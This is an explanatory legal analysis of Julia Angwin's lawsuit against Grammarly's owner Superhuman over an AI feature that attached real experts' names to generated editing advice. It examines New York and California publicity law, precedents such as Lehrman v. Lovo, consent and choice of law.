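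At least one competitor did ask for consent. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* describes how GPTZero, a company best known for software that detects AI-written text, offered the magazine's Wes Fenlon a one-time fee of $2,000 to help create a template of a game reviewer. Fenlon's name had also appeared in Expert Review. Greg Altman, a television producer, had already agreed to train a model to critique comedy sketches.

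The offer shows that a company could approach experts before using them. It also gives a rough idea of what one company would pay, though the money was for Fenlon's work as well as his identity. He still found the product offensive. The template would have run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so it would have adjusted the output of a model trained on what he considers stolen material, however carefully he explained his editing. His consent would have solved the problem with Grammarly's use of names, but not the problem that bothered Newton more.

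### "A deepfake of my mind"

Angwin told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that after she read about the feature, one friend wrote to say she might have a legal claim, and another sent her a video of the tool at work. He had given it an article from The Markup. She was horrified to see bubbles with her name pop up beside the text "as if I was editing", much as her comments would look in Google Docs.

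*It Ain't Me, Babe* (2026), a Simple Justice blog post responding to Angwin's *New York Times* essay, quotes her as saying that her living depends on her ability "to craft a phrase, to synthesize an idea" and to make readers care. Grammarly had sold an imitation of that ability without asking her. She said the company had also made "fake editor versions" of others, including the late feminist author bell hooks and Mar Hicks, a professor of data science.

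The phrase "a deepfake of my mind" helps explain why this use of her name felt worse than most. A celebrity's name on a mug might suggest that the celebrity likes it, but an editor's name on a comment suggests that she has read the draft and thought about it, and people normally pay an editor for that judgment. The phrase also shows that a person can feel copied even when nobody has used her face or voice.

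The word "deepfake" overstates what the software did, though. A deepfake is supposed to be convincing, and the sentence about Meta did not convince Angwin. A commenter at Language Log wondered whether the imitations were more or less disturbing for being so unconvincing. No public evidence shows that Grammarly had built a detailed model of how she thinks. It may have needed only her name and a general idea of her reporting.

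The old law Angwin is using protects her name, so it doesn't require a copy of her mind. She also wants Congress to turn the right of publicity into a federal law. FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026) quotes her as writing that some states restrict the right to advertising and some protect only celebrities. She considers the No Fakes Act, a Senate bill against unauthorised "digital replicas", too narrow.

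That bill covers realistic copies of a person's voice or visual likeness, so it would not cover a text comment with a name on it. Her phrase is a good argument for protecting more than faces and voices, but it is less helpful in deciding where such protection should stop. A law against imitating someone's mind might also cover a person who asks a chatbot to edit like Stephen King, and perhaps a student who has learned to write like him.

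### Why deception matters to the quarrel but not to the claims

Mehrotra told Patel that the lawsuit clearly lacked merit by "a layman's test", because the feature was "just not impersonation". Patel replied that Angwin's claims concerned the commercial use of people's names without their consent. Mehrotra then said he would leave the legal arguments to the court, but repeated that Grammarly had only attributed its sources. Columbia Journalism Review saw a "profound disconnect" between him and the journalists in the interview, and on this point he was addressing impersonation while Patel was addressing consent.

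Patel was right about the complaint. All four claims concern the company's use of names without consent or what it gained from that use, so Angwin could win on any of them even if every customer knew a machine had written the comments.

The public argument is still mostly about deception, partly because deception makes the injury easier to understand. Angwin gives the example of a user who follows "her" advice, gets a bad grade or a poor performance review, and blames her. Users who knew she had nothing to do with the advice would have little reason to blame her. LegalReader quotes her as saying that the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex", and that it was appalling to have her name on terrible advice.

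Journalists may also be unusually sensitive to this kind of mistake, because inventing a quotation is among the worst things a reporter can do, and crediting it to a real person makes it worse. Grammarly had put invented advice under the names of people whose careers depend on quoting others accurately.

The insults show how easily critics confused different complaints. Maureen Ryan, a writer working on a book, published *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026) on 10 March, while the company was still offering its opt-out. She objected that firms like Grammarly expect the people they harm to do the work of stopping them. But "plagiarists" is the wrong word for this feature, because Grammarly passed off its software's words as someone else's, or came close to it, rather than passing off someone else's words as its own.

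Bonifield wrote that the names gave the suggestions "an appearance of authority that they didn't really have". This explanation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled, since a user might know that King had never seen the draft and still take a comment more seriously because his name was on it. That is enough to make the name commercially useful, which is closer to what Angwin's claims are about.

A clearer disclaimer would have helped with only part of the dispute, because Grammarly would still have lacked the experts' permission even if users had understood where the advice came from. Evidence that users were misled may still help Angwin, because it would support her account of the harm and make the company's gains look less fair.

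### The claims she did not bring

A plaintiff can rely more on deception than Angwin has. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes a lawsuit by two voice actors, Lehrman and Sage, against the AI company Lovo. They brought 16 claims, including breach of contract, copyright infringement and violations of New York's publicity law and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Unlike Angwin, they had sold recordings to the company, which they accused of using them to make voice clones. Lovo marketed the clones under invented names, while Grammarly used real people's names for advice that nobody had given.

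To claim false endorsement, Angwin would naturally have sued under the Lanham Act. She would have had to show that Superhuman's use of her name was likely to confuse customers about whether she was connected with Grammarly or had approved its advice. Her lawyers might have needed a survey of users, and the company would have pointed to its disclaimer. Her allegation about what Grammarly wanted its customers to believe closely resembles the factual basis of such a claim, but the claims she brought don't require her to prove it.

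For defamation, Angwin would have had to identify a false statement of fact about her that Grammarly communicated to someone else and that damaged her reputation. She would also have had to prove fault. If the court considered her a public figure, as it might with a well-known journalist, she would have had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Advice such as "Sharpen the opening" is unlikely to damage her reputation. A very foolish suggestion might harm an editor's reputation, but the court would have to consider what Grammarly said under each person's name, which would be difficult in a case about hundreds of people.

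A copyright claim would have required Angwin to prove that she owned the copyright in a work and that Superhuman copied protected expression from it. The published comments under her name contain no sentences identifiable as hers. She could have argued that the company copied her articles internally, but there is little public evidence of which sources the software used. Mehrotra told Patel that Superhuman would "sit on top of the models" and leave the fight over their training to the companies that make them.

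American copyright law also gives writers no general right to be credited for their work, or to keep their names off work they didn't do. It does give both rights to the makers of certain works of visual art, so a painter can object when someone puts her name on a painting she didn't make. Angwin has no equivalent right under that law over a sentence about Meta that she didn't write.

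## New York's law on using a name for trade without consent

Angwin's New York claim relies on a law that resulted from a dispute over a flour advertisement. Around 1900, the Franklin Mills Company advertised its flour with prints of a girl named Abigail Roberson, whom it described as the "Flour of the Family". Her mother sued on her behalf. *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* (2018), an article in a New York State Bar Association journal, reports that Abigail said people who recognised her had jeered at her, and that the shock had confined her to bed under a doctor's care. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her four to three. She had not claimed that the picture was libellous, and the majority held that New York's common law gave her no right of privacy.

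*The New York Times* ran an editorial against such "savage and horrible practices" and said that if no law covered them, it was high time for one. The legislature passed one in 1903, with two short sections that are now Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law.

Angwin's complaint dates the law to 1909, but it was first enacted as chapter 132 of the Laws of 1903. The New York State Senate's *Civil Rights Law* (1909) shows that the code now containing the two sections became law on 17 February 1909, as part of a consolidation of the state's statutes. The mistake doesn't affect her claim.

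Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue, and the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law* describes the two sections as providing similar rights enforced by different means. The law has covered names from the start, and the legislature later added voices and likenesses.

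*Roberson* still affects how judges read the law. New York has no common-law right of this kind, so a person whose name a company uses can rely only on the statute, which courts have often read narrowly. Superhuman will presumably quote a 1990 Court of Appeals decision that called the statute "strictly limited" to commercial appropriations without consent, while Angwin will presumably quote a lower appeals court's 1982 warning to judges against obeying it "grudgingly".

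### Whose name, and where

Angwin has to prove that Superhuman used her name, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without her written consent. Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), who sits in the court where Angwin filed her case, applied the same four-part test in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* to the voice clones that the actors Lehrman and Sage had sued over. His ruling is the closest precedent she has, but one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another, so Judge Koeltl could disagree with it.

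Angwin should have little trouble with the first part, because Grammarly displayed her full name beside a biography that fits only her. She also doesn't have to be famous. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, a guide by the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, explains that the law protects people whether or not their identities have commercial value.

Mehrotra's statement that a language model chose the names does little to help Superhuman. Under Section 51, a person can win ordinary damages without proving what the company knew. The company's knowledge matters to exemplary damages, an extra sum meant to punish.

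The named expert must be alive, which excludes Carl Sagan and bell hooks. Since 2021, New York has had a separate right for the dead, in Section 50-f, which lasts for 40 years. But it covers only people domiciled in the state when they died, according to the definitions in Counsel Stack's *§ 50-F — Right of publicity*. hooks was living in Kentucky. Angwin makes no claim under that section.

The requirement that the use take place in New York could be more difficult than it first appears. Angwin alleges that Superhuman provided Expert Review to at least thousands of people in the court's district and that it has an office in New York City. The users matter more than the office. Oetken found it enough, at the start of a case, that many of Lovo's customers were in New York and the company had not excluded the state from its online marketing. He distinguished an earlier case about promotional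 material a theatre company had prepared in New York for an audience elsewhere.

But Lovo offered the cloned voices to all its subscribers, while Expert Review showed different names for different drafts, so thousands of New Yorkers could have used it without seeing Angwin's name. She will eventually need evidence that at least one New Yorker saw it, and Superhuman's logs are the obvious place to look.

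The subclass Angwin proposes consists of people who lived in New York, but a claim under Section 51 depends on where the company used the name. A Brooklyn novelist whose name appeared only on a screen in Ohio would belong to the subclass but might have no claim under this law.

### Whether a name inside a paid product counts as trade

New York courts treat advertising and trade as separate purposes, and either is enough. Advertising means using the name in an advertisement or some other appeal for customers. Trade is broader, and Oetken drew on earlier cases to define it as including any use that "would draw trade to the firm".

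Some of the experts named in the feature may be able to prove that their names were used for advertising. Grammarly's help page, since removed, had screenshots with the names of King, Tyson and Sagan. Oetken thought Lovo's online tutorials could count as promotion because they showed prospective customers what the software could do, and the same reasoning could apply to a help page. But nobody has published an advertisement with Angwin's name in it, so her own claim probably depends on proving that her name was used for trade.

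Superhuman can argue that Angwin's name appeared too late to attract customers. Customers saw the words "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" only after they had subscribed, opened the editor and submitted a draft. The launch press release did not name any experts, and Mehrotra calls the feature "buried" and says few people used it.

Superhuman could also point to Section 50-f, which refers to names used "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" (Justia, *50-F*, 2022). Sections 50 and 51 have no such phrase, and the company might argue that the legislature would have included one if it had wanted them to cover a name that appears only inside a product.

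Courts have previously ruled that a business does not use a name for trade merely because it makes money from something containing the name. In *Stephano v. News Group Publications* (1984), a model objected to a magazine's use of his photograph in a column about new products. The Court of Appeals ruled against him and said it made no difference if the magazine had chosen the picture to increase its circulation and profits. An animal trainer lost a similar case in 1952 over the broadcast of his act at a sports event, although advertising paid for the broadcast. In *Rand v. Hearst Corp.*, the court allowed a publisher to print Ayn Rand's name on the cover of another author's book, in a quotation from a review that compared the two writers.

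*Rand* closely resembles Angwin's case, since the publisher used a famous writer's name to help sell something she had not written. But all three cases involved publishing or broadcasting, where New York courts read the statute narrowly to protect speech. They will help Superhuman only if Judge Koeltl thinks comments from a writing program deserve similar treatment.

Angwin's best reply on timing is that Grammarly customers pay $12 a month and can stop, so they decide more than once whether to buy. Oetken accepted that Lovo's tutorials could help the company "retain subscribers it already had", as well as find new ones. By that reasoning, a feature that gives customers a reason to keep paying draws trade even if they discover it after signing up.

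Angwin's complaint leaves out a fact that helps her, which is that Newton saw her name during a free trial, before he had paid Grammarly anything. He was investigating the feature, so he was not a typical customer, but companies offer free trials to show people what they would be paying for. If other trial users saw her name, Superhuman cannot say that it appeared only after the sale.

An old precedent also supports a claim over a name used inside the product itself. In *Binns v. Vitagraph Co. of America* (1913), a film company had re-enacted a collision between two ships and used the name and picture of a man called Binns. The Court of Appeals upheld his claim, even though cinema audiences would normally have paid before they saw him on the screen. It stressed that the film was mostly imaginary. The court later took a similar view of a biography of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn that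 was full of invented dialogue, which is at least loosely comparable to invented editing advice. Right of Publicity Roadmap describes *Binns* as hard to reconcile with more recent decisions, though the Court of Appeals has declined to overrule it.

*Flores v. Mosler Safe Co.* (1959) also helps Angwin. A safe manufacturer reprinted a news report about a fire in an advertisement, adding sales copy about protecting valuables. The report mentioned Flores by name. The Court of Appeals rejected the company's argument that his name was incidental to the advertisement and let him sue, even though he had not written the report or endorsed the safes, and nobody would have thought he had. If an accurate mention in a news story can be a commercial use, Mehrotra's argument that Grammarly was only crediting its sources does not fully answer Angwin's claim. Her case differs, however, because her name appeared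 in a comment on a draft rather than in an advertisement.

Courts in other states have faced a similar problem with companies that sell access to yearbooks or personal records. The rulings listed in *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, are mixed. A publicity claim failed against a commercial database with a free trial in *LaFleur v. Yardi*, while people-search companies have done badly. These rulings don't settle what "trade" means in New York, but they suggest that the free trial might not be as decisive as Angwin would like.

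Her reading of the statute is still more convincing. If the statute covered only names that customers saw before paying, a company could build a product out of other people's names as long as it showed them only after the sale. Oetken wrote that even without formal advertisements, Lovo had "clearly" used the voices for commercial purposes and to draw trade. In *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, Rothman (2026) also writes that Angwin "likely has a strong case".

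The company may do better by arguing that its use of any one name was incidental, which New York law allows. Angwin was one of hundreds of people whose names appeared for certain drafts. But the names distinguished Expert Review from Grammarly's other suggestions. If using one name would have been an obvious violation, it would be strange for the use of hundreds to make each one incidental.

### Written consent and the opt-out

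Section 51 requires written consent "first obtained", meaning before the use begins. Superhuman has not claimed to have Angwin's written consent. Schneider describes New York's rule for uses that qualify as advertising or trade as "written consent or liability".

Under this rule, a company that wants to use someone's name has to find that person, explain what it wants and wait for an answer. If the person doesn't reply, the company can't use the name. Grammarly instead offered an opt-out and treated everyone who had not objected as willing, including people who had never heard of the feature and would have been furious about it.

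Silence is evidence of agreement only if the person knows there is something to object to. Angwin could not have opted out before she read Newton's article, and the company offered no opt-out until the feature's last days. Even a well-designed opt-out form would not have remedied the earlier months in which Grammarly had been using people's names.

Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51* allows photographers to exhibit samples of their work at their own premises until the person in the picture objects in writing. This opt-out is sensible because someone who has posed for a portrait usually knows that the photographer has it and where to complain. But it makes Superhuman's case harder, because the legislature evidently considered an opt-out and limited it to one trade.

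Superhuman could argue that prior consent is unworkable for this kind of tool, because the company cannot know whom to ask if a language model selects names separately for each draft. But that difficulty came from a design that let the model name anyone. The company could have limited the tool to people who had already agreed, which is roughly what it now promises to do.

Written consent isn't always informed consent, though. In *Cory v. Nintendo of America* (1993), a New York appeals court held that an agent could permanently sign away a client's rights over his image without the client's knowledge. A company could satisfy the statute with a signature from an author's authorized representative. Rothman thinks the test should be whether the person knowingly gave permission for the specific use. By that standard, some arrangements that are legal in New York would be little better than an opt-out.

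Publishing an article does not amount to giving written consent, though Superhuman might look for permission in the experts' published work, which Alex Gay had described as publicly available. Other people may cite an article and argue with it under its author's name without the author's agreement. Most such uses are lawful because they are not for advertising or trade, or because they count as protected speech. That does not mean the author has agreed to every other use.

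New York courts have previously treated rights in a work as separate from rights in a person. In *Shamsky v. Garan, Inc.* (1995), members of the 1969 New York Mets baseball team sued over the commercial use of their team photograph. The defendant had permission from the Baseball Hall of Fame, which reportedly owned the copyright. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, the court held that copyright law did not override the players' rights under the state's privacy law. Superhuman is in a weaker position because it has not claimed any such permission from Angwin.

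Grammarly's owner might have a stronger defense in Section 51's exception for authors and artists. Anyone may use an author's name "in connection with" literary works that the author has sold or disposed of under that name. The exception lets a bookshop put "Julia Angwin" in its window beside copies of *Dragnet Nation* without her consent.

The Court of Appeals has applied the exception broadly. In *Shaw v. Time-Life Records*, the bandleader Artie Shaw objected to the use of his name to advertise new recordings of his arrangements. He had not played on them, but the court held that the exception covered the use because the arrangements were his. Superhuman could argue that its suggestions were also new versions of an author's existing work, but they would have to be much closer to that work than the published examples are. Angwin had not written "Sharpen the opening" or the sentence about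 Meta. The exception might protect a link to her book with her name on it, but it is hard to extend to advice she never gave.

### What the withdrawal changes

Under Section 51, a plaintiff can seek damages for injury already caused and a court order to stop the use. Superhuman's decision to disable Expert Review mainly affects the need for an order. Ending the use sooner may have reduced the damages, but it does not end the claim for past injury.

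Angwin asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, and a permanent one. A preliminary injunction would do little while the feature is off. For a permanent one, she would have to show that Superhuman might do the same thing again. Federal courts are wary of defendants who stop when sued but remain free to resume afterwards, so withdrawing the feature does not necessarily end her request for an injunction.

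Angwin can cite Superhuman's plan to bring back a version of the feature as a sign that the company might repeat the conduct. The company can reply that a version with written consent would be legal, so there is nothing to forbid.

Angwin also requests a rather broad order, which would require Superhuman to comply with New York and California law, as it already must. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail. An order not to display a living person's name on generated advice without that person's written consent would be more useful, and easier to enforce if the feature returned.

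### What Lehrman and Sage won, and what they lost

Oetken's account of the facts in *Lehrman v. Lovo* comes from the two actors' complaint, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. He had to decide whether the law would give the actors a remedy if they proved those allegations.

Lovo sells text-to-speech software. In 2020 one of its employees used an anonymous account on the freelance marketplace Fiverr to hire Paul Lehrman for $1,200. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the company would use the recordings only for research. Linnea Sage had received $400 the year before to record scripts. The buyer told her they were tests for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company.

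In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices, his as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lehrman's was allegedly the software's default voice. When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that the characters were unpopular, with negligible sales, and that it had removed them. The actors disputed the removal. Mehrotra later played down the use of Expert Review in a similar way.

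Oetken ruled on 10 July 2025. He dismissed more of their claims than he kept:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 50 and 51 | Survived | The word "voice" covers a digital copy |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
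| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used the recording itself in its promotion |
| Copyright in recordings used to train the AI | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint had too little information about the training |
| Copyright in the clones' output | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, but not the voice in it |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors had no protectable mark in their voices and did not show false advertising that had injured them |
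| Fraud | Dismissed | The actors had no recoverable loss and were repeating their contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | Sections 50 and 51 displace such claims |

Lovo's main argument against the publicity claim was that Section 50-f mentions digital replicas of dead performers, so the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already said, in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game, that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the older sections, so the legislature had no need to repeat it. Lohan lost that case because the character was not recognisably her. Oetken's reasoning would also weaken any attempt by Superhuman to use the words "on or in products" in Section 50-f against Angwin.

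Angwin's case is easier than the actors' in one respect, because Grammarly displayed her name on screen. The actors had to persuade the judge that an artificial voice with an invented name could be theirs, and they submitted statements from professionals who recognised it. In Angwin's case, Judge Koeltl does not have to decide whether an old word in the law covers a new technology.

It is harder to show that Angwin's name was what Superhuman sold. Lovo's customers paid for voices and could choose Lehrman's for an advertisement or an audiobook, whereas Grammarly's customers paid for help with their writing and the software chose the name. Lovo had also used the clones to promote itself, including in a presentation to investors. It did not argue that the First Amendment or the public interest protected its conduct, so Oetken did not have to consider a defence that Superhuman may well raise.

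The consumer protection claim is probably less useful to Angwin. Oetken let a similar claim against Lovo continue because the company had sold voices to subscribers for their own projects and misled them about their rights. He contrasted this with a case in which an appeals court had treated businesses' use of models' photographs without consent as a private dispute. Grammarly did not sell its customers the right to use Angwin's name, so she would need to focus on whether it had misled them about who was giving the advice.

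A trademark claim might work better for Angwin than it did for the actors. Rothman calls false endorsement "especially promising" if consumers could think the experts had taken part in or approved of Expert Review. Oetken rejected the actors' claim because their voices were the service they sold. He distinguished them from celebrities who sue when someone appropriates their identity and its goodwill, and Angwin's complaint is closer to those celebrities' claims.

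Nobody has tested Oetken's reading of Sections 50 and 51 at a trial in the Lovo case. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo asked him to dismiss only the copyright claim about AI training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows lawsuits against AI companies. He was due to hear arguments on that request on 16 June 2026, but Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company liquidates its assets, and he paused the whole case on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. The July 2025 decision is still useful to Angwin, but she cannot point to a jury verdict in the case or an appeals court ruling that upholds the decision.

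### The unjust enrichment claim

*Lehrman v. Lovo* counts against Angwin's fallback claim, which seeks all the revenue and profit that Superhuman gained unfairly from the named experts. That could be worth more than damages for her own injury if the feature earned the company a lot but did little measurable harm to any one person.

The actors made a similar claim, and Oetken dismissed it in a few lines. Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that the statute "preempts all common law claims" over the use of someone's name, image or personality without permission, which means plaintiffs can sue over such use only under the statute. This follows from *Roberson*. If New York's common law gives people no right to control the use of their names, they can't get one by describing the same wrong as unjust enrichment.

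Angwin pleads the claim "in the alternative", as a second legal theory in case the first fails. But even if a court decides that Grammarly did not use her name for trade, New York law would still treat the statute as her only remedy for the use of her name.

The rule may be less absolute than it sounds in the quotation. Oetken noted a 1988 New York decision that allowed a fraud claim to proceed alongside a Section 51 claim. But fraud involves a lie as well as the use of a name, and Angwin's unjust enrichment claim includes no separate wrong of that kind. She does not say which state's law governs that claim, and her best chance of keeping it is probably to persuade the court that New York law does not apply.

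### The time limit

A person has one year to sue under Section 51. New York courts normally count from the date the defendant first published the material, even if the plaintiff found out later. Lehrman and Sage had not known about the clones, but Oetken saw no basis for extending the limit for that reason.

Angwin's lawsuit is well within the one-year limit. Grammarly announced Expert Review on 18 August 2025, and she sued on 11 March 2026, less than seven months later. Even if the year began on the day of the announcement, before the software had displayed her name, she had until August 2026.

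Other named experts could have more trouble if they sue separately. If the one-year period for suing began when Grammarly first displayed a person's name, someone whose name appeared in September 2025 would have had until September 2026 to sue, even if they had not heard of Expert Review by then. People who don't know about the feature are the least likely to opt out and the most likely to miss this deadline.

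Under the republication exception, a new one-year period to sue starts when a defendant publishes the material again on a separate occasion. Lehrman and Sage needed the exception because Lovo had been using their voices for years. Oetken thought it might apply because Lovo's software kept producing new recordings, which is different from leaving the same photograph on a website. Expert Review also produced new comments each time, so a court could treat each display of a name as a new publication. Someone whose name appeared on the feature's last day would then have until March 2027 to sue.

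Angwin's lawsuit may protect the other people her proposed class would cover. A proposed class action generally pauses their time limit for suing, at least until the judge decides whether they can proceed as a class. If the judge refuses, the time limit resumes, and each person has only whatever was left of their year when Angwin filed.

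## California's right of publicity and which state's law applies

Angwin lives in Manhattan and sued there, but the first two claims in her complaint are under California law, which offers her some advantages. California's statute covers names that appear in a product as well as names used to sell it, and, unlike New York's, it sets a minimum award of $750. It might also give her one set of rules for all the named experts, wherever they live. But a New York court may refuse to let a New Yorker use California law.

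### Two claims over the same conduct

To win the common-law claim, Angwin must show that Superhuman used her identity and appropriated her name to its advantage, that she did not consent, and that she was injured. California's Civil Code section 3344 has similar requirements, but the company must also have used the name "knowingly" and either "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or to advertise or sell products or services.

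| Requirement | Common law | Section 3344 | Expert Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Any use of the person's identity | Use of a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Grammarly displayed Angwin's full name and a biography |
| Knowledge | Not needed | The company used the name knowingly | Open to dispute, because software chose the names |
| Benefit or purpose | Any advantage to the company | The name was in a product, or helped to advertise or sell a product or service | The names set a paid feature apart |
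| Consent | None | None beforehand | Superhuman never asked her |
| Injury | Required | Required | She lost control of her name and received no payment |

California amended Section 3344 in 2025, the year Grammarly launched the feature, but these conditions also appear in the older wording.

Angwin should be able to prove easily that Superhuman used her name without her consent. Proving that the company gained an advantage from it is only slightly harder. In *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), quoted by the legal research site Alexi, a California appeals court described the advantage as one gained "commercially or otherwise", so Angwin need not show that Expert Review made much money. Mehrotra's point that hardly anyone used the feature is more relevant to the size of the award than to whether Superhuman is liable.

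Superhuman may contest injury more strongly, since nobody has publicly identified a reader who thought less of Angwin because of a Grammarly comment. She alleges that the company invaded her privacy, took away her control over the commercial use of her name, associated her with work she had never checked and paid her nothing. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022), the trial judge refused to dismiss a woman's similar complaint about a company's use of her identity, despite the company's argument that she had no injury that would allow her to sue in federal court.

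### What Superhuman had to know

Section 3344 does not define "knowingly". The word matters because, if Mehrotra is right about how the software chose names, perhaps nobody at Superhuman knew that Angwin's was among them until Newton published it.

Superhuman will want "knowingly" to mean that someone at the company knew it was using this particular person's name. That would give it a good defence for most of the time the feature was running, though not against everyone. Whoever prepared the help page knew about Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson. By 6 March, the company also knew about the journalists The Verge had asked it about, and it left the feature running for five more days. Newton's article named Angwin on 9 March, so on this reading her statutory claim might cover only the last two days.

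Angwin needs a broader reading, under which it is enough that the company knew it was putting real people's names on its advice, as it certainly did. Suppose a cereal company has a computer pick faces from a photo archive and print a different one on every box. Nobody at the company could say whose faces they were, but it would be odd to conclude that the company did not know it was using photographs of real people.

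The broader reading is better because the narrow one would reward a company for not looking at what its software produced. Under the broader reading, "knowingly" would still protect an advertiser who invents a dentist called Helen Marsh and then hears from a real dentist of that name. But the statute refers to knowingly using "another's name", and a judge could reasonably take that to mean a particular person's name.

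Neither reading requires Superhuman to have known that it was breaking the law, because "knowingly" in a statute normally refers to the facts and not to their legal consequences. So when Angwin's lawyers write that the company "apparently failed to consider" the rules in California and New York, they are not admitting that it acted innocently.

The common-law claim avoids the problem because mistake and inadvertence are no defence to it, as a California appeals court noted in *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), which arose from Clint Eastwood's suit against the *National Enquirer*. This is a good reason for Angwin to plead both claims, even though they overlap so much.

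### "On or in products"

The phrase "on or in products" covers a name that is part of what a customer buys. The California Supreme Court interpreted matching words in the state's law for dead celebrities in *Comedy III Productions v. Saderup* (2001). The court distinguished putting a star's name on a special edition of a vacuum cleaner from using it in a commercial for the same vacuum cleaner, though either can make a company liable.

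California's phrase "on or in products" could help Angwin a great deal because it concerns where her name appeared. New York's "purposes of trade" concerns what the company used the name for, so she has to answer the argument that customers saw her name only after they had paid. Under California's wording, if Expert Review counts as a product, her name was in it, and it doesn't matter whether that persuaded anyone to subscribe.

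The phrase, however, covers products, merchandise and goods, but not services. The legislature included services in the second half of the sentence, on advertising and selling, so the omission looks deliberate. Superhuman can argue that a monthly subscription to an online writing assistant is a service. Angwin's lawyers lend some support to that argument by alleging that the company provides "services—including the Expert Review tool", although they call the tool a product elsewhere.

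When they apply Section 3344 to the facts, her lawyers rely on the second half, alleging that Superhuman used the names to sell access to Expert Review and products linked to it. They quote the words "on or in products" but never say that the names were in a product. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, and they could ask to amend the complaint, but the omission is strange because the phrase would spare them an argument about timing.

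Some recent cases support the theory they did choose. Reface is an AI app that swaps users' faces with those of celebrities. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), the free version adds a watermark that users can remove by paying for a subscription. Young, a reality television contestant, alleged that the watermarked clips used his likeness to advertise the paid version. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) reports that the trial court refused to dismiss the case. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc*, Judge Orrick (2022) also refused to dismiss claims against a people-search website that had shown visitors partly hidden profiles of real people as "teasers" for paid subscriptions.

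In both cases the company allegedly showed someone's identity to people who had not yet paid. Newton's free trial is the nearest equivalent in Angwin's case. For customers who were already paying, she would have to argue that the names helped keep them subscribed, much as she would in New York.

The two statutes can lead to different results on ordinary facts. Suppose an editor had told Grammarly over the phone that it could use her name. She would have no claim under Section 3344, because California does not require written consent, but she could still sue under New York's law. A scholar whose name the software produced once, without anyone at the company noticing, could recover ordinary damages under New York's law but might fail under California's because the company did not knowingly use the name.

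Section 3344 also lacks New York's requirement that the use take place within the state. A name that appeared only inside a program sold on disc, and attracted no customers, would fit California's phrase "on or in products" more easily than New York's "purposes of trade".

### Why New York may keep California law out

When a dispute involves more than one state, a court uses choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law governs. A federal court hearing state-law claims applies the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, as Schofield (2014) explained in *Cummings v. Soul Train Holdings LLC*. Judge Koeltl will therefore have to follow New York's rules.

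For publicity claims, New York applies the law of the plaintiff's domicile, the permanent home to which a person intends to return. The rule comes from *Southeast Bank v. Lawrence*, a 1985 case about a plan to name a Manhattan theatre after Tennessee Williams. The state's highest court treated the right of publicity as personal property, which is governed by the law of the owner's domicile. Williams was domiciled in Florida when he died. Under Florida law, only a surviving spouse, a child or someone he had licensed could enforce the right, so his estate could not stop the theatre from using his name.

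In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a federal appeals court extended the rule to living people. The actress Ginger Rogers had sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. She lived in Oregon, which had no statute or court decision on the right of publicity, so the judges had to predict how New York's courts would expect Oregon's courts to rule.

Under the rule, New York law applies to Angwin, even though Superhuman's headquarters are in San Francisco. Her lawyers mention that she has "routinely worked in California" to cover the technology industry, presumably to strengthen her connection with the state, but a person can have only one domicile, however often she travels for work.

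A state appeals court, the Appellate Division, Second Department, has also dismissed a case that looks much like Angwin's. In *Sondik v Kimmel* (2015), Daniel Sondik, a New Yorker, sued because the television show *Jimmy Kimmel Live* had used a video clip of him without his consent. He made the same four claims as Angwin and lost on all of them.

The court considered which state had the greatest interest in the dispute, as New York courts do when someone sues over an injury, rather than treating Sondik's right as property. The show had edited the clip in California, but the court held that Sondik's injury had occurred in New York, where he lived, and that New York had the greater interest in protecting its own resident. Both California claims therefore failed.

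Angwin alleges, "upon information and belief", that Superhuman collected information about the experts, built Expert Review and distributed it to users from its California headquarters. This is more than editing a clip, but the court in *Sondik* rejected the same kind of argument. The actors in the Lovo case before Oetken also sued a California company from New York, and they did not bring a California publicity claim.

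The rest of *Sondik* is less of a threat to Angwin's New York claim. The court dismissed Sondik's New York claim because the show had not used the clip for advertising or trade and the clip fell within an exception for matters of public interest. But it also held that New York's statute ruled out his unjust enrichment claim, which makes it harder for Angwin to keep hers.

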